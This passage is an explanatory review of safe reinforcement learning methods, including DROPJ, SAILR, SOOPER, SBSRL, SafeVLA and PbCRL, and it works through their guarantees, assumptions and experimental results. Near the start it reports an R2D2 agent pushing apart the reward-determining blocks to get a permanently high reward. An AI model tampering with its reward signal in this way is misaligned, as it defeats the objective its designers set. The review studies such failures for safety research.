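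In the second version of the arena, the hazard was a pair of red blocks, and the distance between them determined the training algorithm's reward. Touching a block counted as unsafe because it could corrupt the reward. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, since its reward came from human sketches. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were closer to the apples.

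### Driving inside the learned simulator

ReQueST's search for useful clips is slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that each 50-step clip in Car Racing took over three minutes to compute. The 75 clips used for their best ReQueST model took about four hours, while the user waited. Their method, DROPJ, lets the user produce the clips by driving the car inside the learned simulator. Ten 30-second drives were enough for Car Racing. The user can drive onto the grass on purpose because the driving happens only inside the simulator.

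The user then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call a *justification*. If only one clip is safe, the software records a full-strength preference for it, with a label of 1 for the first clip or 0 for the second. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, and the software records a weaker preference, with a label of 0.75 or 0.25. A tie, or a pair of unsafe clips, gets 0.5. The reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry model. Giving reasons added about half a second to each answer, and 500 answers took 66 minutes.

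Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each trained model on ten drives and measured the share of steps on grass or kerb. DROPJ spent significantly less time there than the same method without reasons (p = 0.02), but it also earned significantly less reward (p = 0.006). The DROPJ car slowed down for bends that the version without reasons took too fast.

The experiments used human labellers, but the paper describes only two. The second independently worked through all 600 questions for DROPJ. Both skipped 172 of them, because the world model had produced visible errors or because the answer was unclear. Where both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The car trained on the second labeller's answers stayed off the grass in all its test drives and earned about three quarters as much reward as DRQV2, a standard algorithm trained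 by trial and error on the true reward. When errors were deliberately added to the safety-related answers, DROPJ withstood an error rate of up to 10% but became unsafe above 15%.

According to the paper, DROPJ had no unsafe states in training, while DRQV2 spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. DROPJ's count excludes the recordings used to build its world model. The researchers made these by playing the game 600 times, for 1,000 steps each, and deliberately included some unsafe driving to stand in for past failures. If the car was on the grass for a twelfth of those steps, the recordings contained as many unsafe steps as DRQV2's whole training. The researchers describe the driving as mostly safe, so the actual number is probably lower.

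A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. Users named the worst danger in a pair of clips, and each danger had its own label strength. With potholes but no other cars, the car touched grass and potholes less when both dangers had full strength and ordinary preferences had 0.75 than when everything had full strength. Lowering the pothole strength slightly, to 0.95, made the car hit more potholes but almost never leave the road. Lowering the grass strength instead had the opposite effect.

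With other cars on the track, the same scheme no longer helped with every danger. Weakening ordinary preferences led to fewer collisions with cars but more contact with grass and potholes. Lowering the strength for car collisions also led the car to hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them.

### What the theorem proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof uses the strength with which each comparison changes the reward model, |p − μ|, where p is the model's probability that the first clip is better and μ is the label. When the model is undecided, p is 0.5, so a safety comparison with a label of 1 has a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary comparison with a label of 0.75 has a strength of 0.25.

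The labels also have an effect that the proof doesn't mention. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the clips. Training on an ordinary comparison, labelled 0.75, stops increasing the difference once it reaches that size. Training on a label of 1 always increases it further, because no finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. A well-trained model should therefore separate safe from unsafe clips by more than it separates fast from slow ones.

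DROPJ gets this effect by weakening ordinary preferences. Without reasons, all clear preferences, including those about safety, already have a label of 1. This weakening helps explain why the safer car was also slower.

These findings support only a tendency towards safety, not a guarantee. The proof considers the pull of individual comparisons when the model is undecided, but the total pull also depends on how many comparisons there are. Two ordinary comparisons pull as hard as one about safety. In the second labeller's session, 325 questions involved an unsafe clip and only 103 did not, so the data favoured safety by number alone. In a plant where danger is rare, ordinary comparisons could easily outnumber those about safety.

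The theorem also sets no minimum penalty for an unsafe step. The planner adds up predicted rewards over a sequence of actions, so enough progress along the track could still outweigh a brief trip across the grass. In the basic version, two unsafe clips count as a tie, so the reward model receives no information about whether driving across a field is worse than touching the kerb. With other cars on the track, stronger safety labels made two of the three dangers more frequent, which shows that the tendency can fail in practice. A system with a hard limit, such as a maximum temperature, would need something stricter, which methods that learn a separate cost limit try to provide.

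### Danger that the recordings don't contain

People can judge a dangerous event in a clip only if the world model can generate it. Kazantzidis and colleagues say the recordings should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. When they added potholes and other cars to the game, they also added recordings that contained both.

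The agent in the apple experiment learned to avoid falls that were missing from the data, which seems to contradict this. But the recordings still showed the edge of the arena from many distances and angles, and the contractor who drew the sketches marked the approach to the edge as bad. The world model only had to predict that walking forward brings the edge closer. This works when a danger has warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its grip opens, so there are no almost-unsafe moments to label.

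A cooling plant has both kinds of danger. When a server room warms gradually from 24 °C to 27 °C, people can mark the warming as bad before the room overheats. But a chiller that shuts itself down when the pressure gets too high may give no warning in the temperature data. If the recordings contain no shutdown, the world model might predict that the room will level off at 26 °C. A person who sees that clip will correctly call it safe, even though the real chiller might shut down.

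Human judgement can't correct an error like this. DROPJ's users skipped clips with visible errors, but a false temperature curve looks just like a true one. Planning makes the problem worse because the controller picks the highest-scoring of many imagined sequences. A dangerous sequence scores higher when the world model fails to predict the danger, so the planner tends to select sequences the model got wrong.

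Even visible errors can cause trouble. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to score any clip too blurry to follow as zero, the same as a view with no apples. That was reasonable for a game, but in a power plant it would mean treating whatever the model can't predict as harmless. Video models have improved a great deal since 2022, which should reduce the blur. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention one, V-JEPA 2, that trained on over a million hours of video. But training on more video of normal operation would not teach a model when a particular chiller shuts down.

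The amount of data seems to matter less than what it covers. In Car Racing, DROPJ lost little performance when its world model trained on 25 recordings instead of 600, although ten were too few. It also worked when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. They did not test training on recordings that lacked a whole type of danger, which is the case that matters most for safety.

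Reddy and colleagues hope to spread the effort of recording over many tasks, but this also needs more evidence. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate world model for each of their six arenas, even though the arenas differed only in size and type of hazard.

None of these four studies used a physical machine. Rahtz and colleagues' "real" arena ran in a game engine, and the "real world" in the DROPJ experiments was the Car Racing game. They test whether a learned copy of a program is good enough for acting in the original, but a game has no worn brakes or drifting sensors, and its designers know every hazard in it. Rahtz and colleagues leave robotics to future work, and Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a laboratory robot as a next step.

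Planning would also be too slow for some machines. Rahtz and colleagues' planner needed about 15 minutes on 50 computers to play a 15-second episode, or roughly 50 seconds for each new plan. A cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes could wait 50 seconds, but a car could not. DROPJ's planner needs much less computation because it compares 15 sequences of 15 steps, while the earlier planner compared 128 sequences of 100 steps. But it also plans less far ahead, which leaves less time to avoid a danger that develops slowly.

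## Does a pretrained policy keep later learning within its limits?

A cautious prior policy makes a machine's first actions safer than random ones, but learning then changes the policy. Suppose a policy trained in a simulator runs the building's cooling plant for a week without overheating the server room. Once learning resumes, each update may move the policy towards warmer water, which saves electricity, and its safe start doesn't prevent the updates from taking it past the temperature limit. The Lagrangian method would eventually correct this, but only after the room had overheated.

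Some researchers therefore keep a copy of the prior policy and hand control back to it when a new action looks too risky. They don't use human feedback, so they test pretraining by itself.

### Falling back on the old policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposed a method of this kind called SAILR. It needs a backup policy that is very likely to be safe from the starting position, even if it is useless at the task. Before each action, SAILR estimates how likely the system is to fail if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It compares this with the chance of failure if the backup policy takes over immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. For example, with a threshold of 2 percentage points, SAILR would block an action that raises the chance of failure from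 2% to 5%.

For the learner, each takeover ends the episode with a reward of −1, so it learns to avoid actions that trigger takeovers. Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy, run without the backup, is about as safe as the backup policy if the learning algorithm solves the training task well.

The learner loses some reward because it can't explore where the backup policy keeps intervening. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, total discounted reward can't exceed 100. If the best policy had a 1% chance of triggering the backup, the proven limit on the loss would be 2. At a 50% chance, the limit would be 100, which is all the reward available, so the proof would guarantee nothing. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods.

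*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues at ETH Zurich, presents a more elaborate method called SOOPER. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a cautious prior policy in a simulator or on recorded data.
2. A world model learns how the system responds to actions. It consists of several neural networks, and SOOPER uses the disagreement between their predictions as its measure of uncertainty.
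3. On the real system, an exploration policy proposes an action. SOOPER predicts the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The prediction is pessimistic, because it includes an extra cost for every step at which the networks disagree.
4. If the cost so far plus the predicted cost reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead. SOOPER repeats this check at every step.
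5. After the episode, the world model trains on the new data, the exploration policy trains inside the world model, and the next episode begins.

The exploration policy may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ × predicted future cost < d

where d is the budget, t is the number of steps already taken and γ (gamma) is a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later costs less weight. Suppose that the budget is 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the first step of an episode cost 2.0. On the next step, t is 1. If the predicted future cost is 3.0, the total is 2.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 4.7, and the exploration policy goes ahead. If the prediction is 3.5, the total is 5.15 and the prior policy takes over.

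SOOPER lets the exploration policy act only if it estimates that the prior policy could take over on the next step and still finish within the budget. In the cooling plant, the controller could try warmer water for five minutes if the prior policy could cool the room again in time. The exploration policy can therefore visit states that the prior policy would never enter by itself.

When SOOPER trains inside the world model, an imagined run likewise ends where the switch would trigger, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. A takeover therefore lowers the learner's return only if the exploration policy could safely have done better, whereas SAILR gives every takeover the same reward of −1.

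The exploration policy also receives a bonus for reaching states where the world model is uncertain. This would be dangerous on its own, as with the earlier optimistic planners, but the check on the real system is pessimistic about the same uncertainty. Kaufmann and colleagues suggested separate policies for exploring and for acting cautiously, and SOOPER combines the two on one machine.

### What the safety theorem assumes

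Wendl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode of learning. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.

The most important assumption is that the prior policy is already safe. It must meet the budget under every version of the system's behaviour consistent with the initial knowledge. Its expected cost from any state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. This last requirement is hard to meet because the exploration policy may hand over control in a state the prior policy has not encountered. A cooling policy that has only handled rooms between 20 °C and 25 °C might manage them perfectly but respond badly to a room at 29 °C.

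The world model's uncertainty must also be *well calibrated*, meaning here that the real system's behaviour lies within the model's predicted range for every state and action. If the model predicts that a room will reach 25 °C, give or take half a degree, but the room can reach 28 °C, the pessimistic estimate is too low and the switch may come too late.

The remaining assumptions are that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the system's behaviour is smooth, meaning a small change in the state or action has a limited effect. A chiller that shuts down when its pressure crosses a threshold violates the smoothness assumption.

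The practical version of SOOPER uses neural networks whose uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be calibrated, though Wendl and colleagues found them reliable in practice. But if all the networks are trained on logs that contain no shutdown, they may all predict that the chiller will keep running, and SOOPER would then add little or no extra cost.

Some assumptions seem to matter less than others. SOOPER still met its limits when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, even though these errors do not follow a bell curve. It did so because the prior policies, though trained without the errors, were cautious enough to stay safe anyway. In a pole-balancing task, a larger penalty for uncertainty made SOOPER meet its limit more consistently with little loss of reward.

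The theorem concerns the discounted average cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. Discounting also makes late violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation after 300 steps counts about 5% as much as one at the start. The experiments measured undiscounted costs, which are closer to what an operator would care about but aren't exactly what the theorem covers.

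A second theorem bounds the total reward that SOOPER loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. For systems regular enough to be learned quickly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. As the model becomes more certain, its extra costs fall and the prior policy takes over less often. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees explore without regard to reward at first, so they can perform badly for a long time even if they end up with a good policy.

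### Where a safe prior policy comes from

Prior policies can come from a simulator, but a policy that is safe there may not be safe on the real machine. The usual precaution is *domain randomisation*, training in many versions of the simulator with different settings, such as friction or motor strength. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail. If a policy commits 1, 2 and 9 safety violations in three versions, its average of 4 is within a limit of 5. But if the real machine behaves like the third version, the policy will commit 9 violations there and exceed the limit.

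As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch between simulation and reality. Nobody can calculate that mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step, it gives the same state and action to several versions and measures how much their predictions vary. Training then uses the cost

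c + λv

where c is the ordinary safety cost, v is the variance of the predictions and λ is a weight that someone has to choose. (This λ is fixed, unlike the one in the Lagrangian method.) For instance, three simulators might predict that a room will be at 24.0, 24.2 and 24.4 °C in five minutes, which gives a variance of 0.04. If they predict 24, 26 and 28 °C, the variance is 4, and the penalty is a hundred times as large. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree.

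However, SPiDR may also avoid situations that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality. Disagreement between the simulators' predictions is a good guide only if the real machine resembles the simulated ones. If all the simulators leave out the same mechanism, their predictions will agree even when they are wrong.

As and colleagues tested finished policies on two real robots. They report that SPiDR met its constraints without any learning on the robots, while plain domain randomisation underestimated the real constraint cost. Because SPiDR doesn't learn on the real system, it avoids unsafe exploration there, but its policy also can't adapt to changes such as a new rack of servers. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to produce the prior policies for their simulated tests of SOOPER, and SOOPER then continued to learn.

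A prior policy can also come from recorded data. Wendl and colleagues trained one on 2 million recorded steps for a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to a goal past hazards. They learned a model from the recordings and penalized the policy where the model was uncertain, which discouraged it from entering situations the data did not cover. This policy met the constraint and performed reasonably well. SOOPER then improved on it through online learning, stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods.

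The violation count in that experiment starts with online learning, so it excludes any unsafe steps in the recordings. The recordings amount to 2,000 episodes at Safety Gym's usual length.

### Same starting policy, different safety records

The most useful test of whether pretraining is enough comes from Wendl and colleagues, who used five simulated tasks, including swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and driving a race car past obstacles. They trained a prior policy for each task under one set of dynamics, then let it keep learning under another to imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine. For the race car, the pretraining simulator ignored the interaction between the tyres and the ground, and the later one included it.

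The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual form of the Lagrangian method. Every method started from the same prior policy. The researchers averaged each method's cost over 128 runs, recorded the highest average at any point during training, and repeated each experiment five times. The results therefore measure violations during learning, in simulation.

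SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limits on all five tasks. Where another method also met the limits, SOOPER's reward was at least comparable. The paper plots the other methods' costs, but its text doesn't list which of them failed on which task or by how much. According to the *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* project page, SOOPER was also the only method that met the constraint throughout learning in a version of the pole task where the controller received only small greyscale images.

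A safe starting policy was therefore not enough to keep later learning safe. This matters in practice because, as the researchers point out, engineers would normally use CRPO or primal-dual methods to fine-tune a pretrained policy. SAILR has a fallback but still didn't meet every limit, which suggests that the rule for using the fallback also matters. This may be because SAILR judges each action separately, while SOOPER also tracks the cost so far, but the experiments don't isolate that difference.

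Further tests help separate the prior policy's contribution as a starting point from its contribution as a fallback. When Wendl and colleagues added SOOPER's switch to CRPO, CRPO learned safely across the tasks, although it learned more slowly than SOOPER and earned less reward. CRPO had started from the same policy in the main comparison, so the switch probably explains the improvement.

In another test, a robot trained to reach a large goal had to learn to reach one half the size. The researchers combined two ways of starting with two kinds of fallback:

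| Exploration policy starts from | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prior policy | The prior policy (SOOPER) | Learned fastest |
| The prior policy | A hand-written rule that brakes (SAILR) | Met the constraint but learned more slowly |
| Nothing | The prior policy | Did not learn the task in 200 episodes |
| Nothing | A hand-written rule that brakes | Did not learn the task in 200 episodes |

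In this task, pretraining mainly made learning faster. A simple brake was enough for safety because a small robot that stops moving is usually safe. Many systems have no equivalent safe action. A walking robot can't safely stop mid-step, and switching off a chiller overheats the server room. In such systems, a pretrained policy may be the best fallback available, which would make pretraining important for safety.

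The switch also works better when the exploration policy's training accounts for it. In a version of SOOPER whose imagined runs did not end at the switch, the policy had no incentive to avoid triggering it. That version's costs stayed high in the pole and race car tasks, while the standard version's costs fell.

None of these comparisons reports violations for a learner with neither a pretrained policy nor a fallback, so they don't measure how many violations pretraining prevents. But they are good evidence that how often learners with the same pretraining break their limits depends on how they continue learning.

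### Learning on a real car

Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car has to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that track its position. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, and SOOPER then continued to learn on the real track. Over five repeats, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

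In a second version, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded real driving (25,000 steps). SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and met its constraint over five repeats. The simulator-trained policy did the driving in these recordings, so this version also relied on a simulator to start safely.

Unlike the studies of imagined behaviour, both experiments count violations on a real machine while it learns. The car can hit tyres and still meet the constraint, as long as the contact is gentle enough on average. The penalty for a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at half the speed incurs a quarter of the penalty. The penalty for leaving the arena is 1 per step.

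In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested another method, SBSRL, on the same kind of car. SBSRL draws several plausible versions of the system's behaviour and requires the policy to meet the budget in every one, instead of adding a penalty for uncertainty. If the budget is 5 and a policy uses 3.1, 4.0, 4.6 and 5.3 in four versions, SBSRL rejects it because the last value exceeds the budget, even though the average is 4.25.

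SBSRL also handles exploration differently from SOOPER. SOOPER uses a bonus for uncertainty, which must be tuned to avoid too much or too little exploration. Vignola and colleagues replace the bonus with a second constraint, which requires each episode to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. The constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest expected reward already meets it. Training stops when no safe policy can meet it any longer, because little is left to learn.

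Their theorem also promises an expected cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability. It requires enough samples for at least one of them to be very close to the real system. The number needed is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of quantities that describe the state, B limits how far the real system can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. To get a sense of the scale, set B and φ to 1 and δ to 0.05. A system with 4 state variables then needs about 1,200 samples. One with 45, the number of measurements the race car's controller receives, would need about 6 × 10²⁹. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very large and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. The safety of the real car is therefore an experimental result, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

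In two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limits throughout training in all five repeats. A version that applied the constraint only to the average prediction broke the limits in both tasks. The real-car experiment used a prior policy from recorded driving and had three repeats. SBSRL earned more reward than the prior policy and stayed within its constraint, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

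This comparison on real hardware supports the view that a pretrained controller has to account for its model's uncertainty. Three repeats on one small car are not much evidence, though, and the researchers chose a task in which the car can collide safely.

### Episodes, resets and single moments

Wendl and colleagues name two main theoretical and methodological problems that SOOPER leaves open. One is that it learns in separate episodes, with a reset after each. On the race track, the car returns to a starting position before the next attempt. The safety argument relies on these resets because it assumes that the prior policy is safe from the starting states. Each episode also begins with a fresh budget.

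A power grid or an occupied building runs continuously, and nobody can reset it to an earlier state. An operator could treat each day as an episode, but heat stored in a building's walls after an afternoon of poor control would still be there the next day. The prior policy would therefore have to be safe from whatever state the previous day left behind.

The other open problem is how to guarantee safety in particular states with high probability. SOOPER limits an expected total, so it can't guarantee that the server room is very unlikely to exceed 27 °C at any given moment. Vignola and colleagues describe the same two problems as future work for SBSRL.

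### Large pretrained robot models

Robotics researchers increasingly start from *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Most learn by imitating large collections of demonstrations, and some are then trained further with reinforcement learning. They are far more capable than the small prior policies that suffice for race cars and simulated pendulums, but their pretraining usually aims at completing tasks, and nobody has verified that they are safe.

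*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to fine-tune such a model with a safety constraint. Training took place in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes, which the researchers filled with hazards such as tight corners, groups of fragile objects, a knife on the edge of a table and hot stoves. A typical violation adds a cost of 1 for each unsafe step.

They compared the finished model with FLaRe, which also combines imitation with reinforcement learning but has no safety constraint:

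| Task | FLaRe, success | SafeVLA, success | FLaRe, cost | SafeVLA, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that overall cost fell by 83.58%, which matches the drop in the sum of the three costs. The improvement didn't reduce success, but the fetching robot still had a cost of about 8 per attempt, which could mean several broken glasses in a real kitchen.

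Their results also include SPOC-DINOv2, a model trained only by imitation, which fetched the object in 14% of attempts at an average cost of 14.0. FLaRe succeeded more than four times as often, at about three times the cost. Part of the higher cost may be because a robot that gets further into a task has more chances to knock things over. On the other two tasks, FLaRe's cost was somewhat lower than SPOC-DINOv2's. Reinforcement learning without a safety constraint can therefore make a pretrained robot more dangerous, but it doesn't always do so.

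This comparison counts only violations by finished policies in a simulator. It shows that constrained fine-tuning can produce a safer robot model, but not how many violations the robot would cause if it kept learning after deployment.

A later paper, *VLSA* (2025), argues that SafeVLA's retraining is resource-intensive and makes safety a soft objective that can be traded against reward. It proposes a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained fine-tuning but runs it inside a learned video model, which predicts the risk of collision before the robot acts.

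Tayal and Nambi (2026) say in *ShieldVLA* that Lagrangian fine-tuning often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Their method trains the model to pursue reward only where it can remain safe, and to focus on recovery when it nears danger. They report a safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average across five benchmarks, and a higher success rate.

ShieldVLA also removes the need to label safety costs by hand. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model score the robot's behaviour against a written rubric, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to write a rule for each kind of hazard and Wendl and colleagues had to write a formula for hitting a tyre.

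## Can safety limits be learned from human judgements?

The constrained methods discussed so far needed someone to write a cost function. In driving, that can be as hard as writing a reward function. For example, how closely a car can safely pass a cyclist depends on speed, road width and what the cyclist seems about to do. People can usually judge from a video clip whether a pass is safe, so several research groups have tried to learn the cost function from human judgements.

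### One score for safety and performance

The simplest approach puts everything people care about into one reward model and adds it to the reward for the task. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, analyse this approach for a crowd of people who want different things but all dislike danger. The combined reward is

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × learned reward

where ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose.

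Suppose a delivery car is stuck behind a cyclist. Squeezing past gets a task reward of 3 because it saves time, and a learned reward of −2 because people dislike it. Waiting gets 0 from both. If the task reward has weight 1 − ω and the learned reward has weight ω, the total for squeezing past is 3 − 5ω, so the car waits only if ω is above 0.6. If a more urgent delivery raises the task reward for squeezing past to 6, ω has to be above 0.75. The learned reward is higher for waiting in both cases, but the car still squeezes past if ω is too low.

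Lin and Brown prove that such a reward model can at least rank clips correctly, assuming that everyone's dislike of an unsafe step outweighs anything else in a clip. For clips of 50 steps, if a person's other preferences add or subtract at most 1 point per step, the penalty for an unsafe step would have to exceed 100. Everyone then prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks them in that order. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the gap between safe and unsafe clips will be, so the right ω still has to be guessed.

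A separate cost model learns only from safety judgements, and the policy maximises the task reward while keeping the learned cost under a limit. The Lagrangian method sets the penalty weight ω, so nobody has to guess it. This protects the cyclist only if the limit is set correctly.

### Comparisons can't show where "safe" ends

A cost model can learn from comparisons in the same way as a reward model, with the signs reversed. If C_A and C_B are the total learned costs of clips A and B, the Bradley-Terry model predicts

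P(A preferred to B) = exp(C_B) / (exp(C_A) + exp(C_B))

If both clips have L steps, adding the same constant b to the cost of every step raises both totals by Lb. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(Lb), which cancels out, so the prediction stays the same.

For example, suppose clip A shows a car passing a cyclist 1.5 metres away and clip B shows one passing 0.8 metres away. Each clip has ten steps, and a clip counts as unsafe if its total cost is above 0. The first cost model below gives every step of A a cost of −0.3 and every step of B −0.1. The second model adds 0.2 to the cost of every step, and the third adds another 0.2.

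| Cost model | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance that a person prefers A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −1 | 88% | Both passes are safe |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 88% | Only A is safe |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 88% | Neither is safe |

All three models fit the comparisons between ten-step clips equally well, however many comparisons are collected. A person who prefers clip A has judged that 1.5 metres is better than 0.8 metres, but has not said whether either distance is acceptable.

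Reward models have the same freedom. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that comparisons fix only the relative order of clips, not the reward of each step. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy's total changes equally. But a safety limit compares the total with a fixed number, so the constant affects which policies are allowed. Comparing clips of different lengths would help determine the constant, but it would not show how much danger people consider too much.

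The missing information can come from asking whether a single clip is safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat the answer as one more comparison, between the clip and an imaginary clip that lies exactly on the limit. The imaginary clip has a learned cost of 0, so

P(clip is labelled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

where C is the learned cost of the real clip. Suppose that a person labels A safe and B unsafe. The first cost model gives these labels a combined probability of 95% × 27%, or about 26%. The second gives 73% × 73%, or 53%, and the third gives 26% again. Training on the labels therefore favours the second model, in which the limit lies between the two passes.

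### Correct labels and a wrong average

Safe RLHF, a method developed for language models, trains its cost model on both comparisons and safety labels. Li and colleagues found that this approach can still produce unsafe policies in control tasks. A constrained Markov decision process limits the average cost, and a cost model can label and rank every episode correctly but still get that average wrong.

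In ten episodes with a true cost budget of 20, a policy might have a cost of 10 in seven episodes and 50 in the other three. Its average cost is then 22, which breaks the constraint. A cost model might give each of the seven safe episodes a cost of −1 and each of the three unsafe ones a cost of 2. These costs label every episode correctly as safe or unsafe, but their average is −0.1, which is below the learned limit of 0, so the policy passes.

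According to Li and colleagues, this happens because true safety costs have a long tail. A robot that collides once is often left in a bad position and collides several more times. The standard Bradley-Terry model tends to learn a more symmetrical spread of costs, which leaves out the worst episodes.

Their method, *Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (PbCRL), pushes the learned costs of unsafe episodes higher. In the standard model, an episode with a learned cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being unsafe. PbCRL subtracts a margin, which Li and colleagues call a *dead zone*, from the cost before calculating this chance. With a margin of 1, the same episode gets only 73%, so training keeps raising its cost, and it reaches 88% only at a cost of 3. If the three unsafe episodes in the example each move from 2 to 3, the average cost becomes 0.2 and the policy correctly fails.

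Li and colleagues prove that the margin gives the learned costs a heavier tail than the standard model does. The tail's size depends on the margin, and the proof doesn't show that it is right. They tested different margins in a Safety Gymnasium task where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost budget of 20. The final policy had a cost of 28.1 with no margin, 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. Reward was about 8% lower with a margin of 2 than with no margin. The researchers could see which margin worked best because the simulator reported the true cost, but an operator who needs to learn the cost wouldn't have that information.

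PbCRL also adjusts the margin during policy training by comparing the share of episodes that the model classifies as unsafe with the share labelled unsafe. This comparison doesn't require true costs, but it doesn't measure the average cost. In the example above, the model correctly classifies three episodes in ten as unsafe whether their learned cost is 2 or 3, so there would be no difference to correct.

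### How PbCRL compares

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with three other methods. PPO-BT, their adaptation of Safe RLHF to control, uses the standard Bradley-Terry cost model. RLSF, an earlier method, learns whether each step is safe or unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian received the true cost. The table shows the final policy's average true cost over five runs, with its reward in brackets.

| Task (budget) | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
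|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push a box (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Press a button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

PPO-BT went 20% to 35% over budget, while PbCRL stayed within it on average. PbCRL earned a third less reward than the method given the true cost in the pushing task, but almost as much in the other two navigation tasks. On three further tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, PbCRL again stayed within budget, while PPO-BT exceeded it on two.

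RLSF was safe mainly because it did very little. Its learned cost was about 90 per episode in the first task, where the true cost was 8, so it became far too cautious. Li and colleagues attribute this to collecting feedback on long stretches of behaviour, because RLSF is known to perform worse when each judgement covers a whole episode. RLSF may therefore do better than this comparison suggests in settings where people can label short clips.

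A cost model's accuracy at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones poorly predicted the cost of the policy trained with it. In the button task, PPO-BT's cost model was right 82% of the time and PbCRL's 80%, yet PPO-BT's policy had a cost of 50.8 and PbCRL's 37.5. Choosing between the cost models only by their accuracy on held-out labels would have selected the one that produced the higher-cost policy.

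In two simulated highway tasks, the car incurred a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08 against a budget of 0.1, while PPO-BT exceeded the budget in both tasks. The long-tail explanation fits these results less well. Li and colleagues report the distance between learned and true costs for only one of the driving tasks, and it was almost the same for both methods (5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for PPO-BT), so something other than the shape of the costs may have made PbCRL safer in that task.

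In the robot and driving tasks, a program gave all the feedback, using the true cost. Each method could use up to 20,000 answers, which would take a person about 44 hours to give at the pace of the DROPJ labelling sessions. The program's answers also contained no errors. When Li and colleagues flipped 10% of the preference labels in the goal task, the distance between PbCRL's learned costs and the true ones rose from 16.8 to 36.8, though it was still smaller than PPO-BT's.

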